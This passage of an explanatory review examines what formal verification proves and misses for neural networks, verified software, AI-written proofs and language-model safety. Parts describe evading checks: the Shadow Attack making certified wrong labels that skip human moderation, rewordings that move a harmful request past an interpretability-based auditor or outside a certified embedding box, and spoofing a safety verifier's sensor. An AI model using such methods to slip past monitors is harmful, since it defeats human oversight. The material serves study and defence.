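Running the network is an easy way to check a counterexample, but users usually have to trust the verifier when it reports that none exists. If the verifier also output the steps of its proof, a much simpler program could check them.

Plain intervals could verify the small network once the range was split at 0. A written proof of this would list the two halves, with the ranges of the ReLUs and the lower bound for each. The checker would confirm that the halves cover the whole range and redo the arithmetic. It would not have to choose where to split or which bounds to use, which is the complicated part of a verifier.

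Several research groups have developed such proofs for neural networks, and Ladner and colleagues say that requiring them in the competition is a longer-term goal. The proof for a large network may be very long because it has to include every case that branch and bound considers. The checker would also have to account for rounding in the deployed network, or it would only confirm a proof about the idealised one.

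### Altered pictures with strong certificates

Some attacks succeed even if the verifier is perfect. In *Breaking Certified Defenses* (2020), Amin Ghiasi, Ali Shafahi and Tom Goldstein made pictures that a classifier both mislabelled and certified. They called their method the Shadow Attack because many of the changes look like soft shadows or tints.

The attack searches for a change that pushes the picture deep into the region of a wrong label. It keeps the change smooth and similar across the three colour channels, so that people still recognise the picture and see nothing suspicious. It does not strictly limit the total size of the change, which can be many times the certified radius. The classifier then gives the wrong label, and because the picture is far from any point where that label changes, the certificate is strong. The attack worked against both randomized smoothing and networks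 with certificates from bound propagation, and the certified radii were often similar to those of unaltered pictures.

These certificates are all valid because the label, though wrong, stays the same for every picture close to the altered one. The original picture may also have had a valid certificate, with a radius too small to include the altered picture.

The Shadow Attack is most dangerous if a system treats a certificate as a sign that an input is genuine. For instance, a moderation service might send uncertified pictures to a person and accept the labels of certified ones automatically. An attacker could use it to avoid the human check. Certified accuracy doesn't measure this risk, because it describes ordinary test pictures with known labels.

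### When the right answer changes

Certificates can also cover too many inputs. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), by Florian Tramèr, Jens Behrmann and colleagues, describes small changes to a picture that alter what it shows but not the classifier's answer. Some of the classifiers were provably robust to these changes, so their certificates guaranteed the wrong answer.

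Suppose a classifier reads handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the opponent may change each pixel by up to 0.4. Starting from a white 4 on a black background, the opponent can draw a grey bar across the open top, and many people would then read the digit as a 9. If the classifier is certified against all such changes to the original image, it must still label the altered one a 4.

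At a radius of 0.5, the specification is contradictory because the opponent can turn every picture into the same uniform grey one by moving each pixel to 0.5. A classifier with correct certificates for both a 4 and a 7 would have to give the grey picture both labels. A higher certified accuracy at such a radius is therefore not always an improvement. Tramèr and colleagues found that training classifiers to ignore small changes can make them worse at noticing the changes that matter.

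The same flaw in the specification produces false alarms. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, by Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, examines counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found. In one, a picture of a 0 also looked like a 6, and the network changed its answer from one to the other. This violates the specification, which requires the label to stay the same, even though either answer is reasonable.

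To measure how often this happens, the researchers had nine other classifiers label each MNIST counterexample and 13 label each CIFAR-10 counterexample. They counted a counterexample as a false alarm if about 30% of these classifiers agreed with the network's new label. They then checked the results by hand for one network of each kind.

| Network | Counterexamples | False alarms according to the other classifiers | False alarms after the hand check |
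|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 695 | 48 (7%) | 79 (11%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 615 | 12 (2%) | 35 (6%) |

Most counterexamples were therefore genuine errors, even on MNIST, where digits often resemble one another. Afzal and colleagues also tried a more flexible specification. It accepts any label that enough of the other classifiers give the original picture, so both 0 and 6 can count as correct for a digit that looks like both. On the same MNIST network, false alarms fell to 22 of 682 counterexamples, and the number of pictures with a proof rose from 294 to 307. However, this specification relies on labels from other networks, which can make the same mistakes. The hand check found that 13 of the 48 MNIST alarms dismissed on the basis of those labels were genuine errors.

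Better engineering can deal with rounding, differences between machines and bugs in verifiers, though it takes some extra computing time and lowers certified accuracy somewhat. It can't stop the Shadow Attack or correct a certificate that covers a digit altered into a different digit, because the proofs in those cases are already right. Changing the radius doesn't solve both problems, since a larger radius would cover more of the soft shadows but also more pictures whose correct label is different. The specification would need a perturbation set that includes only the changes people ignore, and distance between pixel values doesn't separate those from the changes that matter to people.

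## The record of verified software and protocols

Certified neural networks are mostly research systems, so their proofs have little track record in use. Engineers have verified ordinary programs and protocols for much longer, and some of these have faced real attackers for years. A correct proof rules out certain failures as long as its assumptions hold, but the record can still show how often proofs turn out to be wrong and how often systems fail in ways the proofs didn't cover.

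### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is a very small operating-system kernel, with about 8,800 lines of C code, and one of its main jobs is to keep programs apart. Its developers proved that the code does only what its specification allows. The seL4 project points out that this also excludes whole classes of common errors, such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. Further proofs cover integrity (no program can change data without permission) and confidentiality (no program can learn another's secrets). On some processors, an automatic tool also proves that the compiled kernel matches the C code, so users don't have to trust the compiler.

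seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions. On ARM processors, the developers assume that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code are correct. The proofs also leave out about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel. The hardware must work as modelled and be free of tampering. Devices such as network cards can often write to memory without going through the processor, so a bad driver could overwrite the kernel, and those drivers must be verified too. The developers also worked out by hand some of the conditions under which memory behaves normally while the kernel runs, and they admit that "you have to trust us that we got all necessary conditions".

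The confidentiality proof has a known gap. It covers *storage channels*, in which one program leaves information where another can read it, but not *timing channels*. Suppose a spy program and a victim program take turns on one processor and share its cache, a small, fast memory. The spy fills the cache with its own data. The victim then uses one part of the cache, pushing out the spy's data there, only if a secret bit is 1. When the spy runs again, it times its reads of its own data, and a slow read means the bit was 1. The proof still holds because the victim never wrote anything that the spy could read, but the spy has learned the secret bit.

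*Time Protection* (2018) treats separating programs in memory as a solved problem and separating them in time as an open one. A better kernel alone can't solve the second problem, because some of the x86 and ARM processors tested had no instruction to clear certain internal state, and sometimes no way to switch off the feature that used it. Researchers have since been adding the necessary hardware requirements to seL4's proofs.

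### CompCert under random testing

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that most of its translation from source code to machine code is correct. Yang and colleagues (2011) tested it along with many unverified compilers in *Finding and understanding bugs in C compilers*. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs whose meaning the language standard fixes. If the same program gives different results when compiled by two compilers, at least one of the compilers is wrong.

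In three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. CompCert's mistranslations came from parts without a proof. All the other compilers had bugs in the middle stage, which optimises the program, but CompCert had none there. By early 2011 its developers had a version in which Csmith could find no mistranslations. The blog post *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes the researchers' estimate that they had spent about six years of processor time trying to find one.

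This is good evidence that the proof kept bugs out, because the same tests found bugs in every unverified compiler. Later tests were less informative. In one run of a million random programs, CompCert made no errors and the popular compiler GCC made one. In a second run, neither made any. A million tests without an error put the same upper limit on the share of programs a compiler gets wrong, whether or not it has a proof. But the proof also covers programs that Csmith would never generate, including any that an attacker designs to trigger a compiler bug.

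### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several computers that have to agree with one another even if some crash or messages go missing. The protocols for this are notoriously hard to get right. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs found in a study of three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. The researchers found the bugs by reading the code and testing it with faulty networks and disks.

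| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | a duplicated network packet makes a server apply an old update again |
| Specification | 2 | a check meant to test one value tests another, so it always passes |
| Verification tools | 3 | a crash in the prover counts as a successful proof |
| Verified protocol code | 0 | |

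The researchers spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for protocol errors. The bugs they found were instead in a few hundred lines of connecting code, specifications and scripts, a tiny fraction of what the proofs relied on.

An attacker could exploit some of these bugs. In Verdi, a client could hide a second command inside a request by adding a line break. The server then sent two replies where the client expected one, so each later request received the reply to the previous command. The verified code handled every command correctly, but the proof assumed that the connecting code would pass requests on unchanged.

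In IronFleet, a correct program hid an inadequate specification. IronFleet recognises repeated requests and carries out each one only once. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines of code, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had never meant to guarantee this property, and added a comment to the code saying so. The proof would not have protected users who expected this guarantee.

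The worst tool bug involved a script that read the verifier's output. The script stopped at the first message, that there were no errors, and missed the next one, that the prover had crashed. The prover included in IronFleet's download crashed on startup because its libraries were of the wrong type. Together, these faults could make the script approve any program, even one containing an obviously false statement.

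### The Wi-Fi handshake

When a device joins a Wi-Fi network secured by the WPA2 protocol, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on an encryption key. Researchers published a proof in 2005 that this *handshake* produces a secret key even if an attacker alters or replays messages. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke the handshake with an attack they described in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*. According to the paper, nobody had found a weakness in the handshake in its previous 14 years of use.

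The encryption combines each packet with a string of apparently random bits, called a keystream, which the device calculates from the key and a packet number. The number starts at zero when the device installs the key and goes up by one with every packet, so no keystream should ever repeat. The attack changes that:

1. The access point sends the third message. The device installs the key and replies.
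2. The attacker blocks the reply, so the access point sends the third message again.
3. The device installs the same key a second time and resets the packet number to zero.
4. The next packets use the same keystreams as earlier ones.

Encryption uses the operation ⊕, which compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ. If packets p₁ and p₂ share a keystream *k*, the attacker sees c₁ = p₁ ⊕ k and c₂ = p₂ ⊕ k. Combining them cancels the keystream:

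c₁ ⊕ c₂ = p₁ ⊕ p₂

An attacker who can guess the first packet, which may be a standard greeting, can calculate the second. The attacker never learns the key, so the property proved in 2005 still holds.

The cryptographer Matthew Green explains the failure of WPA2 in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017). Other researchers had proved the encryption secure as long as no packet number repeats under the same key. The handshake proof showed that the key stays secret, but it didn't model when a device installs the key or what else happens then. Unlike the 1989 proof about the Needham–Schroeder protocol, both of these proofs appear to be correct, but nobody had proved that the handshake meets the condition the encryption depends on. The official standard contained no formal description of the handshake's states, so programmers had to work from fragments of pseudocode. On Android 6, a repeated handshake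 message replaced the key with zeros.

Checking the repair required a far larger model. The discoverers proposed countermeasures in 2017, then found ways around them in 2018 and proposed better ones. In *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, Cremers and colleagues (2020) built the first model detailed enough to detect the attack. It includes the handshake, the encryption, a second handshake for group keys and a sleep mode, which can all affect one another. They used it to prove that the patched protocol resists such attacks. The standard is more than 3,000 pages long, so the model leaves a lot out.

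### Proofs written by AI in 2026

Until recently, proofs about real programs took years of expert work, so few existed. In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic and the verification company Theorem published a much larger set in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. Anthropic's model Claude wrote these proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

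The work started from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which tests open-source software by *fuzzing*, or running it on huge numbers of random and altered inputs. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short program that passes any string of bytes to the library. The test fails if the program crashes. Claude's task was to show that no input causes a crash, rather than only that no input tried so far does. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the property as a normal exit, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers build into their code).

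The proofs cover 239 entry points and every input under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never test a noticeable share of them. The proofs also have no perturbation radius, so they include inputs that don't resemble ordinary ones.

The work produced about 180 million lines of proof, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed around 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. The proof assistant Rocq checks every step, so nobody has to read the proofs. People still have to read the statement that Claude proved and trust Rocq and the models of the processor and operating system.

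Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One bug was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Attempting a proof is a good way to find such bugs because a proof has to cover every case.

The guarantee applies only to the listed entry points, so a program that calls the same library in another way may still crash it. It also covers only code compiled for RISC-V, a processor type simpler to model than the x86 chips in most PCs and servers, and it assumes that Linux behaves as modelled. Proving properties of compiled code removes the need to trust the compiler, but the same library compiled for another processor needs a new proof. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a proof about a complete x86 program running on Linux, so the restriction to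 RISC-V may not last.

An experiment on lean-zip, a file-compression program, gives some idea of how well AI-written proofs stand up to attack. Ten AI agents had written the program and proved parts of it correct in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes having a Claude agent look for bugs in the code, with the proofs removed so they wouldn't discourage it. After about 106 million fuzzing runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the verified code, but two bugs outside it.

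One bug was in the part that reads archive files, which had no proofs. The other was in the Lean runtime, the unverified code that every Lean program depends on. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves *n* + 24. A malicious archive can set *n* to 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest whole number that fits in 64 bits. The sum then wraps round to 23, so the runtime reserves only 23 bytes and the program may write far past the end of them. This is an implementation gap like the one rounding causes in neural networks, because whole numbers in a proof don't wrap round unless somebody models the overflow.

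One of lean-zip's main theorems is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. The theorem covers only files that lean-zip compressed itself, so it doesn't apply to the file an attacker would send, which no correct compressor would have produced.

### What one "formally verified" machine had assumed

SP1 Hypercube, made by Succinct Labs, runs a program and produces a short cryptographic proof that the run was correct, so others don't have to repeat it. In October 2025, Succinct announced that it and another company, Nethermind, had used Lean to verify 62 types of machine instruction. Cody Gunton of the Ethereum Foundation reviewed the claim and counted 51 with complete and correct proofs (*On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, 2026).

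| Instructions | Claimed | Properly proved | What was wrong with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and logic | 41 | 40 | one theorem had contradictory assumptions |
| Jumps, branches and related instructions | 10 | 7 | one theorem excluded valid cases; two instructions had no theorem |
| Memory | 11 | 4 | six proofs were unfinished, four of them with the wrong specification; one instruction had no theorem |

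The theorem that excluded valid cases missed a bug. A jump instruction called JALR adds two numbers to get an address and then has to set the last binary digit to zero. If the sum is 1,001, the program should continue at address 1,000. SP1 left out the last step and then rejected 1,001 because it isn't a multiple of 4. The theorem was true, but it assumed that the sum is always a multiple of 4, so it didn't cover the inputs that failed. An ordinary test suite exposed the bug. It made valid programs fail but didn't let false results through, although an attacker might have been able to use it to stop the service. Succinct fixed it in the next release.

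A copying mistake made the assumptions contradictory by requiring the same value to be both 0 and 1. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean accepted the proof even though it established nothing. A colleague of Gunton's found the problem by having an AI agent list every theorem with its assumptions and judge whether they were reasonable. After correcting the mistake, the reviewers could easily prove the intended theorem, so the instruction had been right.

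Even the 51 good theorems each cover only one instruction. Proving that a whole program runs correctly also requires showing that results pass properly from one step to the next and that memory keeps its contents. Succinct had openly listed these as assumptions. The two Wi-Fi proofs had the same weakness, in that the parts were sound but nobody had proved the connection between them.

### Errors in specifications

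A proof checker can't determine whether a specification matches what its author meant. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, measured how often the two differ in CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming problems. Each problem has a description in English and a specification in Lean, written by people. Three AI systems compared the specifications with the descriptions, and the researchers inspected the strongest system's results. They judged 80 of the specifications to be arguably wrong, and the benchmark's creators accepted all 80 judgements.

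In 48 of the 80 cases, the author made a mistake writing the idea in Lean. The most common mistake was writing "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". For example, "if the list has any items, the answer is the largest" would become "the list has items, and the answer is the largest". No program can satisfy the second version when the list is empty. In 21 cases, the author misread the description.

A specification that is too weak is more dangerous than one that is too strict, because the strict one is usually discovered when the proof fails. For example, if a specification of sorting requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Depending on the AI system, between 24 and 34 of the flawed specifications in CLEVER ended up with a program and a valid proof that the program met them.

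An error rate of one half is probably much higher than the rate in a system like seL4, where experts worked with the same specification for years. But the problems in CLEVER are short exercises, and larger programs give more room for error. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficulty shifts to choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. Their employer sells help with those choices, but the audit supports their argument.

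### Why code is easier to verify than learned behaviour

A program "does not crash" if it uses only memory that belongs to it at every step and exits normally at the end. This definition is exact and applies to an XML reader as well as a music player, which is why Claude could turn existing tests into theorems for 123 libraries. Some programs also have an exact definition of what they should compute. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression program zlib follows its published standard.

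Code also tends to contain the reasons why it works. Suppose a loop copies *n* bytes into a space of *n* bytes. A counter *i* starts at 0, and while *i* is less than *n*, the loop writes to position *i* and adds 1 to *i*. Every write is therefore at a position between 0 and *n* − 1, inside the space. This argument covers every *n* and any content because the programmer wrote the condition to make it true. Training gives a neural network weights that work but no such conditions, so a verifier has to calculate bounds and split cases. If a proof about code fails, a programmer can often fix the fault in a few lines, whereas a network needs retraining and may lose accuracy.

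A neural network can easily meet the no-crash property too, even if it labels every picture "cat". People want it to recognise what is in the picture, but nobody has an exact definition of that. Researchers use robustness to small changes in pixel values as a substitute, which has the problems shown by soft shadows and altered digits.

The less technical parts of ordinary software are also hard to specify. A banking website may show one customer another's statements without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such violations of a program's unwritten rules *logic bugs*, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automatic tools detect. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, compares a database to a car's engine, whose function engineers can define, and a user interface to its seat, whose quality depends on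 taste. Keles therefore thinks people should name the properties they have proved instead of calling whole programs "formally verified".

### Who gets into the record

Developers of verified systems usually kept them small and left out features that would be hard to verify, which by itself probably makes the systems more reliable. A fair test of verification would therefore compare them with equally small systems that equally skilled people had built and tested without proofs. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, makes this point about the study of the 16 bugs, and asks which technique gives the most reliable software for the same resources.

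Fonseca and colleagues found 12 protocol bugs among 555 faults that users and developers had reported in four unverified distributed systems over a year. They declined to compare these totals with those for the verified systems, because most of the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. The smallest, LogCabin, is about the size of the verified prototypes and had one protocol bug in the sample. Finding no protocol bugs in three verified systems is encouraging, but given these numbers, it could partly be luck.

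The AI-written proofs have their own selection effects. The count of 239 proved entry points excludes any where the proof attempt failed. The libraries had also already been tested with OSS-Fuzz, so the bugs that were easiest to find had probably been fixed before Claude started.

The number of known failures also depends on who looks for them. Wi-Fi is in billions of devices, yet a flaw in its handshake went unnoticed for 14 years. Few people attack research prototypes, and attackers who find a way into a verified system have good reason not to disclose it.

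The older successes may also be a poor guide to newer proofs. When a proof took years, its authors risked their reputations on it, other experts reviewed it, and later projects built on it. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, to far more than those reviewers can read.

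## Attempts in open environments: perception, language and AI agents

In open environments, nobody has a formula for which inputs are "nearby" or which outputs are "harmful". Whether an XML parser writes outside its memory has a definite answer, but there is no such test for whether two photographs show the same road or whether a chatbot's answer would help someone make a poison. Researchers therefore use substitute definitions that a verifier can handle, and the value of the proof depends mostly on how well those definitions match what people meant.

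### Generated pictures instead of a camera

If a neural network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images, a proof about the aircraft's path has to account for the image the camera would produce at each position. No simple equation gives that image, so researchers have trained a *generative model*, a network that turns a few numbers into an artificial image, and connected it to the controller.

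The combined network, as Ladner and colleagues describe it, has four inputs. Two give the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the error in its heading. The other two, each between −0.8 and 0.8, represent changes in the surroundings. Because there are only four inputs, a verifier can split the input region directly, as it can for the ACAS Xu networks. In the LinearizeNN benchmark of the 2026 verification competition, the task is to prove that the network's output stays close to a linear formula in each part of that region. A proof about whole trajectories could then replace the network with the formula plus an allowance for error.

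Such a proof covers every picture the generative model can produce from the permitted inputs. For any one position and heading, those pictures vary only with the last two numbers, while real ones vary with rain, shadows, tyre marks and dirt on the lens. An opponent who alters a few pixels almost certainly creates a picture outside the set, so the proof doesn't cover even the tiny changes that an ordinary image certificate does. A verifier could allow for some pixel error around each generated picture, but would then have to show that every real picture lies within that allowance. The verifier could test this on photographs but couldn't prove it.

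Another benchmark, cGAN, combines two networks. One draws a vehicle on the road ahead at a requested distance, and the other estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier has to prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. The combined networks have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. The property is that the two networks agree, so it can hold when both are wrong. If the first draws a car at 20 metres as it would look at 30, and the second estimates 20 metres from that picture, the proof still succeeds.

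Generative models can also describe changes that people ignore, which pixel distance does badly. A slanted 7 may differ from an upright one in a large share of its pixels, but a person still reads it as a 7. In a third benchmark, a generative model takes a handwritten digit and a few numbers that describe a slanting distortion, and draws the distorted digit. The verifier must show that a classifier reads every digit in this set correctly. Of the network's 792 inputs, 784 are for the original digit and eight are for the distortion. The distorted digits are a more sensible perturbation set than a box around the pixels, but they cover only one kind of distortion, and only as the generative model learned to draw it.

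### Camera movements in a fixed room

The MetaRoom benchmark uses dense three-dimensional maps of indoor scenes, rather than a learned model, to calculate the picture a camera would take at each position. The task is to recognise which of 20 kinds of object the camera is pointed at as it moves along one axis or turns about another.

The perturbation set lets each pixel vary independently between the lowest and highest values it takes during the movement. The set therefore includes pictures that no camera position could produce, such as one in which the left half has shifted and the right half hasn't. A successful proof still covers the real movement.

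The movements are extremely small. Ladner and colleagues give radii of 0.00001 metres and 0.00025 degrees as examples. A proof at the first radius covers 0.02 millimetres of travel, so covering one metre would take 50,000 proofs, and covering ten degrees of rotation at the second would take 20,000. A robot that can do both at once would need a billion proofs to cover every combination, and it can also move and turn in four other ways. The radii probably have to be this small because a pixel at the edge of an object can abruptly change colour when the camera barely moves.

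The map also records the room at one moment. If someone moves a chair or switches off a lamp, the pictures change in ways that no camera movement in the old map would produce.

### Boxes around sentences

Pixels can change by tiny amounts, but the smallest change to a text is one character, which may reverse its meaning, as when "now safe to take" becomes "not safe to take". Yet a complete rewording may leave the meaning unchanged. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input* (2026) calls formally defining robustness for such inputs an open problem, because nobody has an adequate mathematical model of tokens and of the changes that preserve meaning. It also notes that most defences for language models have no provable guarantees. Defences without guarantees have generally failed once attackers adapted to them.

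Researchers who want a proof usually work with *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a trained network assigns to texts. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers. The safeNLP benchmark uses them for two tasks. One is to recognise when a user is asking whether a chatbot is a robot, since recent EU legislation requires chatbots to disclose this. The other concerns harmful advice from medical chatbots. The researchers prepare each verification task like this:

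1. Take a sentence that the classifier should recognise, such as "Are you a robot?"
2. Generate variants by changing characters and words, and by having a language model reword the sentence.
3. Use an existing network, Sentence-BERT, to turn each variant into an embedding. The benchmark represents each one by 30 numbers.
4. Find the smallest box that contains all of these embeddings, which means a lowest and a highest value for each of the 30 numbers.
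5. Ask the verifier to prove that the classifier recognises every point in the box.

The winner of the 2026 competition settled every task on these small sentence classifiers. Its proofs are valid, but they cover only a box of numbers. The researchers built that box from the variants they generated, and another paraphrase, such as "Is there a person behind this account?", may get an embedding outside it. Nobody has verified Sentence-BERT as part of this benchmark, so there is no proven limit on how far a rewording can move the numbers. An attacker would look for a rewording that lands outside the box and that the classifier misses.

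The box is also far too large. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible sequences of 20 words, most of them nonsense. If each of the 30 numbers could take a million values within its range, the box would contain 10¹⁸⁰ points. At most one point in 10¹⁰⁰ could then be the embedding of such a sequence.

The shape of the box adds to the problem because its corners combine extreme values that may never occur together in a real sentence. A 30-dimensional box has about a billion corners. The largest ball that fits inside a 30-dimensional cube takes up about one part in 50 trillion of its volume, so if the variants form a roughly round cloud, nearly all of the box lies outside it.

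This also makes the counterexamples hard to interpret. The winner found one in more than half of the safeNLP tasks, but each is a list of 30 numbers that the classifier gets wrong, and there may be no sentence with that embedding. An attacker may therefore be unable to use it, unlike a counterexample for an image classifier, which is already a picture.

A set built from synonyms matches real sentences more closely. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (Chen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) developed certificates against synonym substitution for two tasks, detecting toxic text and reducing gender bias. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) describes one way to construct such a set, which is to take the smallest convex shape containing the embeddings of all of each word's synonyms, then combine these shapes for the whole sentence. If a sentence has ten words with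 five options each, the set includes all 9.8 million combinations.

Even this set leaves out rewordings that change the order or number of words. A list of synonyms also ignores context. "Correct" can replace "right" in "the right answer" but not in "the right hand", so the set may include sentences with a different meaning from the original.

### Transformers in 2026

Language models are *transformers*, networks that use an operation called *attention* to combine information from different tokens. For each token, an attention unit, or *head*, calculates a score for every token it can draw on, then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Each score is a product of two sets of numbers that both depend on the input, a product that is harder to bound than a ReLU.

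Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, get tighter bounds by keeping track of the fact that the weights add up to 1. They give an example with three tokens whose weights lie in these ranges:

| Token | Lowest weight | Highest weight |
|---|---|---|
| first | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| second | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| third | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The third token has at least 0.2, so the first two share at most 0.8. The first has at least 0.5, which leaves at most 0.3 for the second. The first token therefore always leads the second by at least 0.2, even though the ranges alone would allow them to tie at 0.5.

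Zhang and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, a language model released in 2019. Earlier researchers had identified two heads in its first layer that detect repeated names. On 60 prompts, the method proved that one head keeps its main target under every change to the embeddings of up to 0.0005 in each number. It could prove this for the other head on only one prompt. The two heads had seemed to do the same job, so the proofs give some new information about how the model works.

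These proofs don't help against someone who types a different prompt. According to Zhang and colleagues, a radius of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest replacement token, so the certified region contains no text other than the original. The proofs can help only against an attacker who can change the embeddings directly.

The results for the whole of GPT-2 are also weaker than proofs. The method approximates the network with a linear function and has to allow for the approximation error. Zhang and colleagues estimate this error from samples and double the estimate for safety. They call the results sound and report that attacks on 450 combinations of input and radius found no counterexample. But sampling can miss the worst error, and attacks can miss counterexamples. Their method also has a provable error bound, but on a small test transformer it was at least 75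 times larger than the estimate.

The table compares what researchers have established for transformers of different sizes.

| Model | Parameters | Property | Strength of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | the label stays the same if each pixel value changes by up to 1 step out of 255 | proofs for 123 of 200 pictures |
| GPT-2, first layer | 124 million in the whole model | a head keeps its main target under tiny changes to the embeddings | proofs |
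| GPT-2, whole model | 124 million | the next token stays the same under tiny changes to the embeddings | depends on a sampled error estimate |

The method took about 45 minutes per sample on a larger version of GPT-2, with 355 million parameters. It certified 41.1% of cases, while attacks found no counterexample in 90.9%.

Memory is another limit, because a verifier must store bounds as well as the network's weights. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, divided verification between two graphics processors. One of their methods, which splits both the weights and the bound calculations, reduced peak memory on each processor from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes for a very wide network with one hidden layer. In deeper networks, the method has to use interval bounds for some steps, and these quickly become loose.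 In one network with three divided sections, a bound was off by 792.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin's other method splits only the storage of the weights and gives the same bounds as a single processor. It reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks and completed a proof for a CIFAR-100 image classifier. All of these networks were ordinary or convolutional, not transformers. They also found that during branch and bound the adjustable slopes for the ReLUs take up more memory than the weights, so splitting the weights alone won't extend verification to much larger networks.

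*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input* is more optimistic and predicts that researchers will eventually verify individual properties of models with billions of parameters. That may well happen, but more computing power won't determine which sentences the perturbation set should contain.

### Looking for "harmful" inside the model

Some researchers hope to recognise harmful requests from a model's internal activity. They train a simpler network to stand in for part of the model and label each of the network's features in terms people can understand. An auditor could then block a request if a feature such as "growing a pathogen" became active.

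Ladner and Althoff tested how well this works when the wording changes. In one example, a small wording change replaced features about growing a pathogen with features about workplace culture, so an auditor relying on them would have let the request through. The model itself may also respond differently to the new wording. When the researchers replaced a single word with a synonym, GPT-2's next-token prediction changed in 21% of cases. Some of these changes may be reasonable, because the best next word can depend on the exact wording.

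Ladner and Althoff also used a verifier to prove a limit on how far the stand-in can differ from the layer it represents. Their verifiers can't yet track a set of sentences through the whole model, so each layer's analysis starts from a new set, built from the values that altered sentences produce there. Retraining one stand-in reduced the proven limit by about 90%. Even so, of the 20 features most active on the original sentence, only two or three provably stayed in the top 20 when the wording changed. An auditor therefore can't yet rely on these features to define harm, at least in GPT-2.

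### Checking actions instead of networks

Another approach avoids analysing the network. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that powerful AI systems should have to supply proofs that they meet safety requirements. The AI would find each proof, and a simple program would check it. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a general framework with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

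The proof may be about an action the AI proposes or a program it has written. Suppose an AI system manages the water tank from the first section, which fails at level 0 or 10. The sensor reads 5, and the AI proposes to fill the tank for three steps. The world model allows for a sensor error of up to 1 unit and for rain that adds up to 1 unit per step. The true level could then be 6, and pumping and rain together could add 2 units per step, raising it to 12.

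The verifier rejects this plan. It also rejects a plan to fill for two steps, which could raise the level to 10. It accepts a plan to fill for one step, after which the level is at most 8. From there, the tank's simple original controller can take over and keep the level from rising further.

This arrangement helps against adversarial inputs because the verifier's decision doesn't depend on why the AI made its proposal. If an opponent fools the AI into asking for three steps, the verifier still rejects the request. The AI can also be any size. But the opponent can still attack the verifier's assumptions. If the opponent lowers the sensor reading by 4 units, the true level may be 9 when the reading is 5, and the approved step makes the tank overflow.

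For programs, the verifier can check a proof about the code, as in the 2026 work on open-source libraries, and reject any program without a proof.

### What the critics doubt

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that such methods won't give strong guarantees about AI in the physical world, because models of the world are too coarse and nobody can measure its starting conditions completely. Other critics point out that most of the harms people worry about have no specification. Nobody has equations for everything a new molecule might do in a human body, for example, whereas a line of arithmetic describes the tank.

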